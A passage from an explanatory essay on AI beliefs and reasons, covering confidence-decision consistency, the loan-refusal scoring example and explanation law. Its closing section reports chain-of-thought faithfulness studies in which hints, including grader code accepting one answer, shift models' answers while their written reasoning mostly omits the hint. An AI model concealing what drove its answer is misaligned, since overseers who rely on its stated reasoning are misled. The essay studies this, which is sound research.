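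In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They tended to search more when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and measure there was almost no connection between the two. In the last experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A model should be more willing to defer to the user when it was less confident initially. GPT-4o did this better than the two Gemini models, which were no more consistent than much smaller open-weight models.

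Pal and colleagues then compared consistency with calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Across their experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17, so a model can report its uncertainty accurately without acting on it. Consistency correlated more strongly with task performance (0.51), which fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that stronger models are more coherent.

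Smolin and Wilder's strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, are newer than any that Pal and colleagues tested, although both studies include versions of Llama 3.1. Pal and colleagues also obtained some of their confidence figures from one-letter answers, whereas Smolin and Wilder's prompts always asked for reasoning and mostly spelled out when to act. A later paper, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), still found a gap between models' confidence and their decisions. The models gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty but kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, and did worse than if they had declined whenever their stated confidence was low. An interpretationist could say that such a model badly wants to answer. But if the penalty hardly affects its choices, saying that it believes it is probably wrong no longer helps much in predicting what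 it will do.

### Changing a belief on new evidence

A believer should also update her beliefs correctly when she gets new evidence. Suppose Jamie says something that a werewolf is three times as likely to say as a villager. By Bayes' theorem, Alex should triple the odds that Jamie is a werewolf, from 1:2 to 3:2, which raises the probability from 1/3 to 3/5. Smolin and Wilder stopped each case at a single moment and did not test whether z changes correctly from one moment to the next.

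The studies that do test this give mixed results. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong, so reasoning correctly from them leads to worse answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models do not update accurately without reasoning first. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* finds that, among models that have not been further trained as assistants, larger and more capable ones come closer to Bayesian updating.

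These failures weaken the claim that models are rational believers, but they don't show that models lack beliefs. People regularly violate the laws of probability too. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026), which supplied part of the theory behind the formula for z, points out that a decision-maker's beliefs can guide its choices as they should without forming a consistent set of probabilities. The failures do limit how far ahead we can predict. If we know a model's z for Jamie now, we can predict its vote now, but we can't safely predict its vote after Jamie's next speech.

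Developers may be able to train this inconsistency away. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) defines a model's reference belief as the average of five probabilities the model gives in response to prompts that don't mention actions or payoffs. An interpretationist should welcome a model whose choices match that average, however the match came about. A representationalist would want to know whether training had given one internal state more influence over the model's behavior or had taught the model to produce matching answers.

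### The case against human-like descriptions

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) worry that researchers describe language models in human terms out of habit. They estimate that the share of research abstracts about language models with at least one such description rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. They accept that these descriptions are often useful, but want researchers to use other approaches as well.

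Ibrahim and Cheng object mainly that such descriptions lead researchers to overlook other questions. If we say that a model deceived a user, we may look for an intention to deceive and treat it as a lasting trait of the model. They think we should also ask what was in the training data, how later training shaped the model's outputs, and whether the behaviour occurs only with this prompt. They favour describing much of this behaviour as role-play.

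The experiment on z addresses part of this worry by showing that the word "belief" can produce testable predictions. It doesn't show that the word leads to the best remedy when something goes wrong. Smolin and Wilder mention that weak models' reluctance to bet could look like risk aversion. A researcher who accepts that explanation might try prompts about courage. Another might check how often the training text warns against gambling, and could find a cause unrelated to attitudes to risk.

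### The model, the instance or the persona

So far, "the model" has meant whatever has the belief. But thousands of people may be using one model at once, and one of them may get the answer that Jamie is guilty while another gets the answer that she is innocent. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" so that he can discuss what has them without first settling whether they are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review his answer to that question and the alternatives.

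Chalmers rejects the model itself, meaning the network with its trained numbers, as the holder of the beliefs. It is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no one set of beliefs fits it. He also rejects the particular computer, because a service may send one part of a conversation to a machine in New York and the next to one in Texas, and each machine handles many conversations at once. This leaves the instance, which is the model together with the text it is processing. Because some services switch models mid-conversation, Chalmers prefers what he calls the thread, which continues through the switch.

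Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread because a model can carry forward internal activity as well as text. In an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude wrote the first word of the new line, and it influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". If another model took over after the opening words, "His hunger", it would receive the text but not this plan, and might end the line differently. Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript really connects one step of a conversation to the next. The experiment suggests that he underestimates the connection, at least while the same model keeps writing.

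The remaining candidate is the persona. Training makes a helpful assistant the usual persona, but a long conversation can lead a model to adopt another. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B had started calling itself a "ghost in the machine". They shifted the numbers stored for the model's own earlier words by about 15% towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a language model every time, whereas without the shift it had always called itself a ghost. This was a preliminary test on one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through the model's stored activity as well as the text of the conversation.

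Personas would matter for belief if they disagreed about facts. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the internal activity in the model that marks a claim as true or false depended on the persona. But playing a role may have a shallower effect. In a study by Sturgeon and colleagues, models that played historical figures such as Charles Darwin kept largely the same representations of what is true. A model playing Darwin may therefore deny that genes exist while still representing their existence as true.

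Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether a new persona is a new mind within the conversation or the old mind with a changed character. One reason to think it is the old mind is that the new persona still has access to what the model worked out under the old persona, much as a man whose personality changes after a head injury remembers his earlier life.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much the choice between model and instance matters. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases from each domain, five times per case, without stating a probability. They then had the model continue each piece of reasoning five separate times and give a probability, for a total of 750 answers per model and domain. About half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing.

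If beliefs belonged only to the model, the piece of reasoning should have made no difference. But the figure leaves out differences between cases, such as a healthy patient and a sick one, and a model's answers may vary far more between cases than within one. In a related test, answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another, though usually less well than answers from the same piece. The simplest interpretation is that training gives a model's instances similar opinions, and each instance then develops its own as it reasons. *From Prompts to Posteriors* fits this, since it finds that stronger models' probabilities are mostly coherent within one conversation but often conflict between conversations. Neither study compares personas. To do so, one could repeat the sixteen questions after a conversation like the one with the ghost and check whether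 z had changed.

A doctor who opens a new conversation to ask why the model recommended a test yesterday is talking to another instance. It has the same training, but unless she pastes in the old conversation, it lacks the reasoning that yesterday's estimate partly depended on.

### From a belief to a reason

Suppose a prompt tells a model to recommend screening for anyone with at least a 20% chance of kidney disease. The model recommends it for a 70-year-old man whose z is 0.3. One possible explanation is that the model recommended screening because it believed his risk was 30%. That belief and the instruction together have the form of what Davidson calls a primary reason.

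But Davidson's driver may have raised his arm to wave to a friend, even though he also had a reason to signal. Smolin and Wilder estimate z from a model's answers, and those answers could agree because the same facts about the patient influence each one separately. Perhaps the model learned from medical texts to recommend tests for people over 65, and also learned to give higher risk estimates for them. Then z would predict the recommendation even though no estimate of risk led to it. To find out, a researcher could change the estimate in the model's written reasoning from 30% to 10%, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the recommendation changes.

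Other considerations may also influence the models' decisions, such as the race and income listed in the patient profiles. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' decisions contained very little information about who had the disease beyond what z contained, so the models are unlikely to have used much medical evidence that z missed. But this check would not detect a tendency to recommend tests for people with higher incomes if income gave no further information about the disease. Even for the strongest models, at least a tenth of the variation in answers remains unexplained. Some of it is due to chance in how models choose words, and some could come from tendencies like this one.

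Even if the estimate caused the recommendation, it would explain only part of it. A second patient might be 45 and have high blood pressure, but also have a z of 0.3. The formula would predict the same decisions for both men. Yet the model may rate one at risk because of his age and the other because of his blood pressure, and z doesn't show which reason applies to which man.

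## A refused loan and the reasons a scoring system can give

The single estimate that predicts a language model's advice does not show which facts about a patient produced that estimate. In a simple scoring system, anyone can see what each fact about a person contributed to the score, but it is harder to say whether those facts were the system's reasons.

Suppose an American lender scores loan applicants with this formula:

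score = 4 × income − 5 × debt + 10 × years at address − 40 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and missed payments are from the past two years. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 100. Nadia earns $40,000, owes $12,000, has lived at her address for one year and has missed one payment. Her score is 160 − 60 + 10 − 40 = 70, so the lender refuses her the loan.

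### Two explanations of one score

Feature attribution divides a score among the facts that went into it. This requires a point of comparison, because a score of 70 is only low compared with another score. Suppose that applicants on average earn $45,000, owe $10,000, have lived at the same address for five years and have missed 0.5 payments. Those who only just passed earn $50,000 on average, owe $18,000, have lived at the same address for two years and have missed 0.5 payments. The table shows the points for each fact, and how far Nadia is above or below each group's average.

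| | Nadia | Average applicant | Nadia's difference | Average among those who just passed | Nadia's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 160 | 180 | −20 | 200 | −40 |
| Debt | −60 | −50 | −10 | −90 | +30 |
| Years at address | 10 | 50 | −40 | 20 | −10 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Total | 70 | 160 | −90 | 110 | −40 |

Compared with the average applicant, Nadia lost the most points for her short time at her address. Compared with people who only just passed, she lost the most for her income, and her debt helped her. Both comparisons use the same formula and the same facts about her.

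A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. In an example from *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tom would have got a loan if his salary had been at least £30,000. Nadia was 30 points short, and each extra $1,000 of income adds 4 points, so she needed another $7,500 of income. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of $47,500. But she would also have got it with $6,000 less debt, three more years at her address, or no missed payment, so a lender who mentions only her income has picked one of four true explanations.

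As the title of that paper suggests, people may also take such an explanation to be about the world. Nadia might conclude that moving house makes people worse at repaying loans, although she has learned only that this lender's formula gives newcomers fewer points.

*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* calls models such as linear regression inherently explainable because they can be explained without any further method. It contrasts an inherently explainable credit model from FICO with CreditOptics, which uses a neural network. If Nadia's lender switched to a neural network, nobody could read from the model how much a missed payment lowers her score. The lender would need a post hoc explanation method, which estimates after the fact which inputs drove the output.

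One such method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of Nadia's application and runs them through the network. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) points out that a straight line can touch a curve at one place but can't follow it everywhere, so the formula for one applicant may be wrong for another. Suppose the network gives 4 points for each thousand dollars of income up to $50,000 and no more points for income above that. LIME would find that income matters a good deal for Nadia and not at all for someone who earns $90,000.

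Another method, SHAP, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice calls it, she pays $10 and Bob adds $10 by joining. If Bob calls it, he pays $15 and Alice adds $5 by joining. Alice's average contribution to the fare is (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50, and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50.

SHAP treats the facts about an applicant as the players. Suppose the network takes 60 points off anyone who has both moved recently and missed a payment, but nothing for either alone. If we start with an applicant who has done neither and add the move first, the score stays the same until we add the missed payment, which lowers it by 60. In the other order, the move lowers it by 60. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns a loss of 30 points to each fact. But Nadia, who did both, would have gained all 60 points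 by staying at her old address.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) argues that in a complex environment, a system can't both perform well enough for practical use and have an explanation that is understandable to people and completely faithful to its behaviour. It recommends explaining only the behaviour that matters for the application, and designing rules for AI on the assumption that explanations will remain unfaithful. Lenders could still accurately explain particular features of a decision.

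Both kinds of explanation are exact for the simple formula. They identify what made a difference to the score, but something can make a difference without being a reason, as the town clerk's hunger did. Philosophers disagree about whether a scoring system has anything like a motivating reason.

### Describing the system by beliefs and desires

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it takes the form of a belief-desire explanation, or something close to it, and tracks the system well enough that someone could use it to predict outputs much better than by guessing.

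On Zerilli's account, a scoring system has two kinds of belief: facts from the application, such as that Nadia has missed a payment, and generalisations from its training, such as that people who miss payments are poor risks. Its only desire is to score applicants accurately. Like Dennett, Zerilli uses "belief" for whatever plays the part of a belief when we predict what the system will do, and he does not claim that machines literally have beliefs.

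He first argues that, in fairness, we should hold a system that takes over a person's job to the same standard of explanation as the person, unless there is some special reason not to. When a council bans tall buildings, for example, residents want to know the few considerations that persuaded most of its members. These would be much more useful to them than scans of the members' brains, even though the scans would be more complete.

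He also argues that we can test an explanation by using it to make predictions. If Nadia's short residence led to the refusal, as the lender claims, we should be able to predict how a change of address would affect other applicants. A human official may have a hidden motive that spoils these predictions, such as friendship with an applicant, but Zerilli thinks that scoring systems are too simple to have hidden motives. A few beliefs can sometimes be enough to predict a system's results. Dressel and Farid found that they could predict the results of a tool for assessing offenders from little more than age and previous convictions, although the tool used 137 variables.

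Zerilli's clearest example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME. They used LIME on a network that classified photographs of wolves and huskies, and found that the network relied on snow in the picture. The wolves in its training photographs had usually stood in snow. Zerilli restates this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who hears this explanation can see that the network classified the pictures on a bad basis, without knowing anything more about it.

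Suppose the lender explains Nadia's refusal by saying that the system believes people with her income are poor risks. Omar has the same income and, like Nadia, has lived at his address for a year and missed one payment, but he owes only $6,000. His score is 160 − 30 + 10 − 40 = 100, so the lender approves him. Someone who relied on the explanation about income would have predicted a refusal, so the explanation fails the test of prediction.

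Once we have the whole formula, which predicts every case, describing it as a set of beliefs adds nothing. Zerilli accepts this, and thinks an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs is just as good if it is brief and predicts well. He also suggests that we should usually expect deeper explanations from simpler systems. So the belief-desire form is most useful for networks, where nobody can give the whole formula.

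Zerilli recognises that explanations of networks can go wrong too. If many features each contribute equally, a short list won't predict the output and a long one will be hard to understand. An explanation may also cite race when the system never received it, because criminal history and age were proxies for it. Zerilli thinks such an explanation is somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts accurately. In other cases we know what influenced a system but not how to interpret it. One system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. They probably recovered more often because doctors treated them more aggressively, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that they needed less care.

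Zerilli makes a good case that these explanations help people judge decisions. If Nadia learns that she lost 40 points because she had lived at her address for only a short time, she can object that she moved to take a better job. But her objection would be just as good if the system had no beliefs, so the explanation's usefulness is not evidence that the system refused her for a reason.

### The person who acts on the score

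*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) focuses more on the person who acts on the output. In its example, a company uses a system to rank job applicants. The system ranks an applicant named April last, partly because she is a Black woman. If the system makes the decision by itself, there may be nobody to blame, because its developers and buyers may have tested it carefully and had no way to foresee this result. Matthias (2004) called this a responsibility gap.

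Baum and colleagues give two arguments for closing the gap. A person who can be blamed has an incentive to decide carefully, and April should be able to demand an apology from someone. They conclude that a human should usually make the final decision, but they allow exceptions, such as a self-driving car that has no time to hand control to its driver.

However, having someone sign the decision isn't enough. Suppose Herbert, the human resources manager, follows the recommendation and rejects April. He reasonably believes that the system is unbiased, because a trustworthy organisation has accredited it. Baum and colleagues hold that people are responsible for an action only under descriptions they are in a position to know. Herbert is therefore responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. If he had known that her race and gender affected the ranking, he would have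 been responsible for both.

An explanation matters even more when the person and the system disagree. Suppose Grace, a loan officer, has read Nadia's file and thinks Nadia will repay, but isn't certain. The system recommends refusing the loan. It may have picked up a pattern that Grace missed, or it may have made a mistake. If Grace can't tell which, her choice between following the system and following her own judgement is arbitrary. She could follow the system only when it agrees with her, but then it would be of little use. Baum and colleagues conclude that she needs to compare the system's reasons with her own. They admit that she might sometimes rely on the system's past record instead, but such records are often hard to establish or no better than the person's own.

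Suppose Grace receives the attribution that compares Nadia with the average applicant. She sees that Nadia lost 40 points for her short residence and knows from the file that Nadia moved for a permanent job, so she can approve the loan and explain why. If she receives the other attribution, she sees a loss of 40 points for income and only 10 for residence. She can't dispute Nadia's income, so she will probably refuse. Whether Grace notices the weak point in the recommendation therefore depends on the choice of comparison, and she may not know that anyone made one.

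In both cases, she needs to know what lowered the score, but she doesn't need to suppose that the system had reasons. Baum and colleagues agree that other kinds of explanation could allow someone to decide responsibly, but they prefer reasons explanations because people already use them to justify actions and settle disagreements. They also deliberately use "motivating reason" loosely, to mean information that plays a certain part in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything.

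Some of them have since defended a bolder claim. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be right to explain AI systems' outputs by the systems' own practical reasons. They start from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. The programme for Utrecht University's 2026 workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, where Schmidt presented this work, describes such explanations as faithful accounts of what drives the outputs rather than convenient fictions.

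### Graff's reply

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues against both Zerilli and Baum and colleagues. Philosophers have two main kinds of account of reasons explanations, and he thinks neither fits post hoc explanations of black-box models.

Accounts of the first kind, such as Davidson's, treat motivating reasons as causes or dispositions. But a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, since the agent must take something to count in favour of the action. Graff argues that it is unclear how the causal states of a black-box model could provide this attitude. Even the simple loan formula illustrates the difficulty. It contains a record of Nadia's missed payment and a rule for subtracting 40 points, but nothing that looks like being in favour of refusing people who miss payments, which Davidson would call a pro attitude.

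A defender could reply that training supplies the missing attitude. If a network gives missed payments a negative weight because this improved its predictions, then a missed payment counts against an applicant by the standard of the network's own task. This makes the weight more like a reason than the clerk's hunger was, since his hunger had nothing to do with deciding well. But the lender chose the task. If its engineers had accidentally swapped the labels for good and bad borrowers, training would have given missed payments a positive weight, and the network would have had no concern with repayment that conflicted with this result.

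Baum and colleagues avoid this difficulty by not requiring a normative attitude. To that extent, they and Graff disagree about whether to call any information that influenced an output in the right way a "reason". Graff thinks this use of the word creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on systems too much. If Grace hears that the system's reason for refusing Nadia was her short residence, she may assume it considered why Nadia had moved. She would be less likely to do so if she heard only that short residence had lowered the score.

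On the second kind of account, a reasons explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation should therefore be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why the decision-maker thought a certain fact mattered. This assumes that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. Graff argues that black-box models, and the methods that explain them, do not meet these conditions.

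Suppose Nadia asks why it should matter how long she has lived at her address. LIME and SHAP can only produce more numbers. The lender's analyst might answer that newcomers have repaid less often in the past. That is sensible, but it is the lender's reason for using the formula. The refusal looks right to a lender who wants its money back, and the formula has no point of view of its own from which the refusal could look right or wrong. Zerilli would say that the system wants to score applicants. But he concedes that, for a tool that simply reproduces the responses it was trained on, this comes close to saying that it wants to do whatever it does. It would be hard to explain to Nadia why refusing her would appeal to a system with only that desire.

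Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, adds that people who give reasons often regulate their later conduct to match, which counts against the argument that people are as opaque as machines. If Grace tells Nadia that she doesn't hold a recent move against anyone, Grace will probably hesitate to refuse the next applicant for having just moved. A SHAP report about Nadia doesn't change how the system scores the next applicant.

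Graff recommends treating the outputs of these methods as causal explanations. This seems right for the loan formula, and Nadia and Grace can still use everything in the table without attributing reasons to the formula.

### Language models that can answer back

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a language model and instructs it to approve applicants who are at least 90% likely to repay. An analyst could still run SHAP on the words of Nadia's application and find, for example, that the word "missed" made approval less likely. Graff's argument still applies, because this explanation is also a set of numbers showing what influenced the output.

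The internal states of the model itself are better candidates for beliefs than the weights in a formula. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, a single inferred degree of belief predicted much of what the strongest models did when the questions and the stakes changed. The lender's instruction might also give the model something like a desire to approve people who will repay. This doesn't settle whether the model takes anything to count in favour of its decision, and Smolin and Wilder note that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. But Graff's first objection is now much less decisive, because the model contains more that could be used to answer it.

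The second objection changes too, because the model can answer Nadia's question about her address and her next question. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom to argue that a system can be a rational agent if it can take part in giving and asking for reasons, however complex its neural network is.

However, Graff requires the answers to be accurate. A language model could give Nadia a persuasive account of why lenders are cautious about newcomers even if her missed payment alone had caused the refusal. The clerk's letter had the same fault. The model's answer may also fail to bind it in the way Peters describes, because another instance will handle tomorrow's application.

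In his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff extends his conclusion to AI systems in general. He argues that existing and foreseeable systems have no moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared activities and reactions within which our words have meaning. If this is correct, a language model would have no moral reasons even if its explanations were always accurate. Someone who rejects this argument can still accept Graff's objections to post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. On their own, those objections leave open whether a language model can act for a reason. The answer would depend largely on whether the reasons it states are the ones that led to its actions.

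### Justifying the model instead

Babic and colleagues agree that post hoc methods fail to provide motivating reasons. They conclude that we should stop looking for such reasons in complex models and instead justify the use of the models by normative reasons. They consider a model justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They hold that people are responsible for providing this justification and are to blame if the decision is unjustified.

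They compare it to an appeal court. A judge who hears an appeal considers whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound. She doesn't usually try to find out what really moved the trial judge, unless there is evidence of a bribe. Babic and colleagues also argue that we can trust things without understanding them. Doctors have used paracetamol for decades although researchers still don't fully know how it works. We may also understand something and have no reason to trust it. A perfectly transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that reduced the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car would be an example.

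A justification can concern the process or its results. In another example from Babic and colleagues, an algorithm ranks 100 patients who need a kidney. The first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the other 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. This ranking would be very hard to justify. Someone might defend it by showing that a fair lottery had produced the order, but Babic and colleagues think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate scarce organs. A lottery might be acceptable for urgent vaccines in an emergency.

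Nadia's lender could try to show that people who score below 100 often fail to repay, that lending to them would harm them as well as the lender, and that the refusals don't fall unfairly on any group. The lender can give these reasons without claiming that the formula has a point of view. They may also be closer to what Nadia wants to know. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people ask why an outcome is right as well as how a system produced it.

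But a good justification for the formula would not show whether the lender had applied it to the right facts. Suppose the missed payment belonged to another woman with the same name. Then Nadia's score should have been 110, and she should have got the loan. She can find this out only if the lender tells her that a missed payment counted against her.

The proposal by Babic and colleagues removes the need for motivating reasons, but justifying the formula still requires some explanation of what causes its decisions. People could object to the rule about sports cars only once they knew about it. Babic and colleagues also suggest that race should perhaps never enter a decision, whatever the consequences. Statistics about who gets loans can raise the suspicion that it has, but an auditor must find out what influenced the scores to confirm this. Babic and colleagues still favour simple models for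 critical decisions where those models work well enough, which would make the auditor's work much easier.

### What lenders must disclose

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give "specific reasons" when they refuse credit. A lender can't just tell Nadia that her score was too low. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence", even if Nadia can't see what this has to do with repaying a loan. So although the regulation uses the word "reasons", it requires the lender to give the main causes of the low score, not anyone's motivating reason or a justification.

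The commentary allows lenders to choose the principal factors in various ways. For example, they can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The table shows these two comparisons, so Nadia's lender could lawfully use either. Her debt would count against her in the first and in her favour in the second.

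In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, published a circular stating that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to understand. It also warned that lenders who use post hoc methods must be able to check that the approximations are accurate. The circular is only guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw it without changing the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the regulation. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on the circular should check that it is still in effect.

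In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar refusal in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that EU data protection law entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not, because neither would be easy to understand. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

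This judgment also requires companies to explain what caused a decision, in a form that lets people challenge it. Telling Nadia that she needed $7,500 more income might be enough. The company should probably also tell her that a missed payment lowers the score, whereas an American lender could simply list "missed payments". The court did not require companies to show that their principles are good, though a person who understands those principles can better argue that they are not.

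Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems. People whom such a decision seriously affects can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role means giving causes. Explaining the main elements might also involve giving Grace's reasons for accepting the recommendation, though the article does not make this clear. It does not expressly require a justification, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

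Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, under an amending law described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so loan applicants probably cannot rely on it before then.

*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that the law concerns an institution's justifying reasons, not the personal motives of its staff. This fits the town licensing office well. If the clerk's colleague had to defend the refusal on appeal, she would cite the rule about old bills, not the clerk's grudge. The argument fits Regulation B less well, because a lender has to disclose the factors it actually scored, whether or not they make the refusal look reasonable.

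### A general right to an explanation

These laws apply to particular kinds of decision. In *Explanation and Agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) argue for a much broader moral right to an explanation, which people have whenever someone makes a choice that significantly affects them and that they do not understand. The right to an explanation of automated decisions is one application of this broader right.

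*No Right to an Explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) rejects a general right to explanations. According to MINT Research's summary, it argues that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Nadia's case suggests how each could be true. If the lender will reconsider any refusal on request, she may not need an explanation. If it uses a neural network, there may be no explanation that is both accurate and easy to understand. If the system treats newcomers unfairly, explaining each refusal separately may not reveal the pattern, but an auditor with all the records could find it.

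These objections are stronger against a right to the system's own reasons than against a right to know the main factors in a decision. Nadia may have a right to correct her records, but she won't know which record to check unless she learns that a missed payment lowered her score. Telling her would cost the lender almost nothing if it used the simple formula.

Taylor argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the purposes for which people want a right to explanation often call for information about reasons, which opaque systems may be unable to provide. This is a serious problem if the reasons have to be the system's. But the lender presumably had its own reasons for using a scoring system, counting the years at an address, and setting the pass mark at 100. Nadia can ask the lender to defend those choices even if nobody can explain exactly how a network reached her score.

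## Hidden hints and the reasoning a model writes down

If a language model decided on Nadia's loan, it could write out its reasoning first, and the lender could send her the text. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether such text mentions what influenced the answer. They added hints to the prompt that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion or worked examples whose right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the hints.

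*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is short for chain of thought) explains the logic of this design. In a simple picture, the question leads to the reasoning, which leads to the answer. If the answers change while the reasoning stays roughly the same, this picture is wrong, because something must be influencing the answer other than through the written reasoning.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the models' written reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on this reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

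### The hint experiment

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested reasoning models with a design like Turpin's. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that favours a particular option. If its answer changes to that option, another model judges whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

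There were six kinds of hint. One was a statement that a Stanford professor indicates the answer is A. Another was code, supposedly from the program that would mark the answer, that accepted only "A". According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

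Researchers call this percentage a faithfulness score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and 40 of its answers change to the hinted option when a hint is added. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the score is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

But some of the 40 answers might have changed anyway, since models choose their words partly at random. To estimate how many, researchers can ask the questions again without a hint. Suppose 8 answers now change to the option that the hint would have named. The hint then accounts for at least 32 of the 40 changes, and the corrected score is 10/32, or about 31%. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, write this correction as

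R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

corrected score = share of mentions / R, or 1 if that is smaller

where p₁ is how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and p₀ is how often it does so without it. Here R is (0.40 − 0.08)/0.40 = 0.8, and 0.25/0.8 is again about 31%.

The hint may also have influenced some of the 8 answers that would have changed without it, just as the clerk may have refused an application out of spite when his supervisor was about to order the refusal anyway. R is therefore a minimum, and the true score may be lower than 31%.

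METR, an organisation that tests AI models, avoids most of this problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by using mathematics questions that have whole-number answers and that the model had got wrong ten times out of ten. If the model then answers correctly when given a hint, it almost certainly used the hint.

### Newer models and different judges

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using more explicit hints than Anthropic's. The models changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and compared its judgments with those of a second method, which accepted any text with a suitable phrase, such as "professor believes", and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, reordering the options, because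 it changed few answers.

| Hint | Mentions, judged by Claude | Mentions, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic marking system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

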